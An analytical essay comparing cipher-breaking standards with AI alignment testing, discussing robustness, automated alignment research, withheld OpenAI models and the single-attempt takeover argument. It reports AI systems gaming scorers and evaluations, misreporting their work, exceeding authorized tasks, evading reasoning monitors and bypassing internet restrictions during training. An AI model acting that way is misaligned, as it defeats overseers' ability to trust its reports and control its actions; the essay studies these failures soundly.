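The standard for breaking a cipher can be very strict. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, published the first attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes less work than trying every key. Trying every key takes 2^128 operations and their attack takes about 2^126.1, so it saves a factor of

2^128 / 2^126.1 = 2^1.9 ≈ 3.7

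A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. With the attack, it would need about 3 trillion.

The attack covers every key, but it sorts them into groups of 65,536 whose calculations overlap, does the shared work once per group and recomputes only the parts that differ. In slides for a talk, Bogdanov and colleagues joked that AES-128 might need renaming AES-126. The Register (2011) used "broken" in its headline and received so many complaints that it added a note explaining what cryptographers mean by the word. The article had said there was no better cipher to use.

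Cryptographers can be this strict because a cipher comes with a numerical security claim, and anyone can check whether an attack beats it. But a break in this sense may be a poor guide to harm. Cryptanalysts have broken both repeated-key XOR and full AES, but only the break of repeated-key XOR lets an attacker read encrypted files.

An AI objective comes with no comparable claim. A developer could promise that at most one answer in 10,000 will be an exploit after a certain amount of training, but somebody would still have to decide which answers are exploits. Carlini describes this difficulty in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers who defend image classifiers have the simple goal of getting the original label right, but he doesn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attackers instead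 search for prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Even if they find none, another way of asking might still work.

Many departures from what the designers wanted are also harmless. Four of the nine flawed rewards in Pan's experiments did no damage as the policies became more capable, and a model does no harm by using whichever style of quotation marks its grader scores highest.

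Tests of more serious behaviour can give conflicting results. OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it attacks anything beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations.

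A failure rate of zero in a test also leaves room for rare failures. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, all drawn from the kinds of situation in which the model will be used.

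### Whether an AI has to withstand every input

Pope thinks it is a mistake to demand that an AI behave well whatever anyone does to it. He argues that any human being, however moral, would act badly under some conditions, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He cares more about whether a person or an AI moves towards such conditions or away from them. People try to avoid torture, and an AI that knew its weaknesses and wanted to avoid them would take precautions too. He expects such an AI to be far easier to build than one immune to every attack.

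The comparison with people is reasonable, but when a person gives way under torture, only that person fails. All copies of a model share the same parameters, so a prompt that defeats one copy will usually defeat the others, and whoever finds it can post it online. Pope's own test also counts against some recent models. In METR's timing task, o3 searched the scorer's calculations for the answer without any user tricking it into doing so.

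Carlini uses a different standard, based on what an attacker can do. He argues that if someone trying to make a model fail can't do it, chance won't do it either, because an attacker could deliberately do anything that might happen by luck. A developer worried only that a model might accidentally learn to deceive its users can therefore learn a lot by asking people to try to make it learn to do so.

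This makes resistance to attack a sufficient standard, since a system that passes is also safe from accidents. But a system that fails won't necessarily have accidents. Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program has bad inputs that an adversary may find but that almost certainly won't come up by chance. Carlini says much the same about his altered photograph of a cat, which he doesn't consider a real threat because nobody is going to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole.

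The standard is sufficient only if the attacker searches at least as well as anything the system will face later. The defence that Carlini broke by changing one character had survived its inventors' own attack. Training isn't purely random, and a long RL run may find an exploit that human testers missed. Testers who attack a finished model also learn only about that version, and further training may change it.

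Whether a system also needs to resist attack depends on what supplies its inputs. A public chatbot will certainly meet people who want to break it. A model that sorts one company's invoices may never meet any, although a fraudulent supplier might try. Training falls between chance and a deliberate attack, because it reinforces the exploits that a policy happens to try. Given his own field's record, Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first.

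### What each defender can change

A cipher's designer gives up most control over it once it is published. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs set the rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a 128-bit key leaks, the user can make a new one by tossing a coin 128 times.

| | Cipher designer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the search | None after publication | Chooses the data, the score and the length of training |
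| View of the attempts | Sees only what attackers publish | Can record every attempt in training |
| Secret advantage | The user's key | At most, some hidden tests |
| Repair | Publishes a new version and persuades users to switch | Retrains or withholds the model |

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a cryptographic key is a test that plays no part in training. Unlike a key, a useful test can't be generated at random, and a model trained on text about AI safety may be able to predict what the test contains. The test also becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between models, and writing a new one takes research.

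Even without a key, a developer's control over training is worth a lot. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, mostly in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which is giving in to whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the resulting model's scores on three to five tests of the fault, and tried again. The researchers measured progress on each test by the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

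closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 per cent has closed a quarter of the gap. The researchers then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if the score on any one test is low. If a method closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.42 but the geometric mean is 0.26. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. This is a little closer to how cryptographers judge a cipher by its weakest point.

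For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untreated model on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers chose for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests seems to have been important, because methods developed against a single test did not generalize.

In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. Even a partial repair improves a chatbot, which then gives in to its users somewhat less often, whereas a cipher that kept three-quarters of a serious flaw would still be useless.

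Monitoring also identified cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more reward-seeking agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

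In a preliminary trial on a much larger model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This comparison probably overstates how well the agent did, because it had been optimizing for that audit. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

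All these repairs began with a fault that somebody had already described and could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no agent sabotages it, because much of the work is hard to judge. Researchers who find no solution know they have failed, but if they find one with an error that neither people nor agents notice, they will go ahead with false confidence.

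### The model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release and shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

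The decision involved a trade-off that cipher designers don't face. Mint reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking off when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. OpenAI also didn't have to discard the model and plans to train the same base further with RL, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. HAWK's designers also withdrew their scheme, but only after someone else's model had found the attack.

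The next release gave less reason for confidence. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The writer argues that similar scores indicate that alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

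Leaving out obstacles resembles the misreporting for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's standard for release evidently allows some such behaviour. That may be sensible. But if a cipher's designers publish a numerical claim, outsiders can check for themselves whether it still holds.

### Failures that can and cannot be undone

A complete failure can do little harm if it comes early enough, as it did with SIKE, a method of setting up shared keys that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. In July 2022 NIST chose it for a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 and, unlike the attack on full AES, left the scheme useless.

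Hardly anyone was relying on SIKE when it was broken. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. The main loss was the time researchers had spent on it.

If people had relied on SIKE alone for ten years, the same attack would have done permanent damage. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when an attack appears. Switching to a better cipher protects later messages but not those already recorded. This is one reason to replace older encryption before anyone has a quantum computer that can break it.

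The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the old cipher, and z the number of years until attackers can break it. Some secrets will come out too soon if

x + y > z

For example, suppose messages must stay secret for 15 years, replacing the cipher takes 10 years and the attack arrives in 20. A message sent in year 8 still uses the old cipher and must stay secret until year 23, but an attacker can read it in year 20.

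During the Second World War, the United States collected encrypted Soviet messages that it could not read. The Soviets had reused some keys that were safe only if used once, and American codebreakers exploited the mistake in a project called Venona, which ran until 1980. Soviet agents had learned of the project by the end of the 1940s, but the Soviet Union could not take back messages the Americans already had.

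AI failures also differ in how far anyone can undo them. A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, or take it offline. But a developer who has published a model's parameters can't recall every copy. Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

The most serious version of this worry concerns an AI that could prevent people from correcting it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue roughly as follows.

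1. Developers can safely learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to overpower humanity.
2. Their methods will eventually have to work on an AI that is strong enough to do so.
3. The stronger AI will have options that the weaker one lacked, so success with the weaker one does not guarantee success with the stronger.
4. If the methods fail on the stronger AI, nobody will be able to fix them and try again.

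They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as often as they like, but once it is in space, they can't reach it to fix a problem they never tested for.

Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he expected them to learn a great deal beforehand from trial and error. He was more concerned that nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a powerful AI.

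Pope questions whether the divide between weak and strong systems will be so sharp. He grants that AI sometimes improves suddenly at a single task, as it did at the board game Go, but says its ability across many tasks has grown much more smoothly. A program can also play Go against itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time, and he sees no equivalent for open-ended work such as scientific research. If ability grows smoothly, the first AI that is too strong to test safely should closely resemble the last one that wasn't, and most of what developers learned from the earlier model should still apply.

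A misaligned AI might also get only one attempt. If it acted before it was strong enough to succeed, people would discover what it was trying to do and could respond.

However, behaviour can change suddenly even when ability grows smoothly, as Pan's traffic simulation showed. Developers also need time to respond. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was quick enough for this incident, but it might not be for an agent that was copying itself elsewhere.

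The failures of 2026 have been small enough for people to survive and study. Christiano and Pope would expect this, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect it of systems still too weak to do worse, so these incidents do little to settle the disagreement.

### What higher stakes change

The single-attempt argument concerns the cost of failure, which is easy to confuse with its probability. Suppose a failure would cost C and has probability p, and the developers will accept an expected loss of at most L. They then need

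p × C ≤ L, so p ≤ L / C

If L is one million dollars, they can accept a one in ten chance of a failure that costs ten million. For a failure that costs ten billion, they need to reduce the chance to one in 10,000. They can use the formula to work out how much assurance they need, but raising C doesn't change p.

Whether training finds an exploit depends on the score and on what the policy tries. If the score does not measure the harm an exploit would do in use, the size of that harm has no effect on the update and doesn't make training find the exploit any sooner. The possibility of a catastrophe is therefore a good reason to test an objective more thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that training will find a flaw in it.

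Human codebreakers, by contrast, choose their targets. An intelligence agency may spend years on a rival's military cipher and no time on a schoolchild's diary, so higher stakes do make a cipher's flaws more likely to be found. The same could be true of a trained model if it had an aim that exploiting a flaw would serve. Anyone who relies on this possibility needs evidence that the model has such an aim, however much damage it could do.
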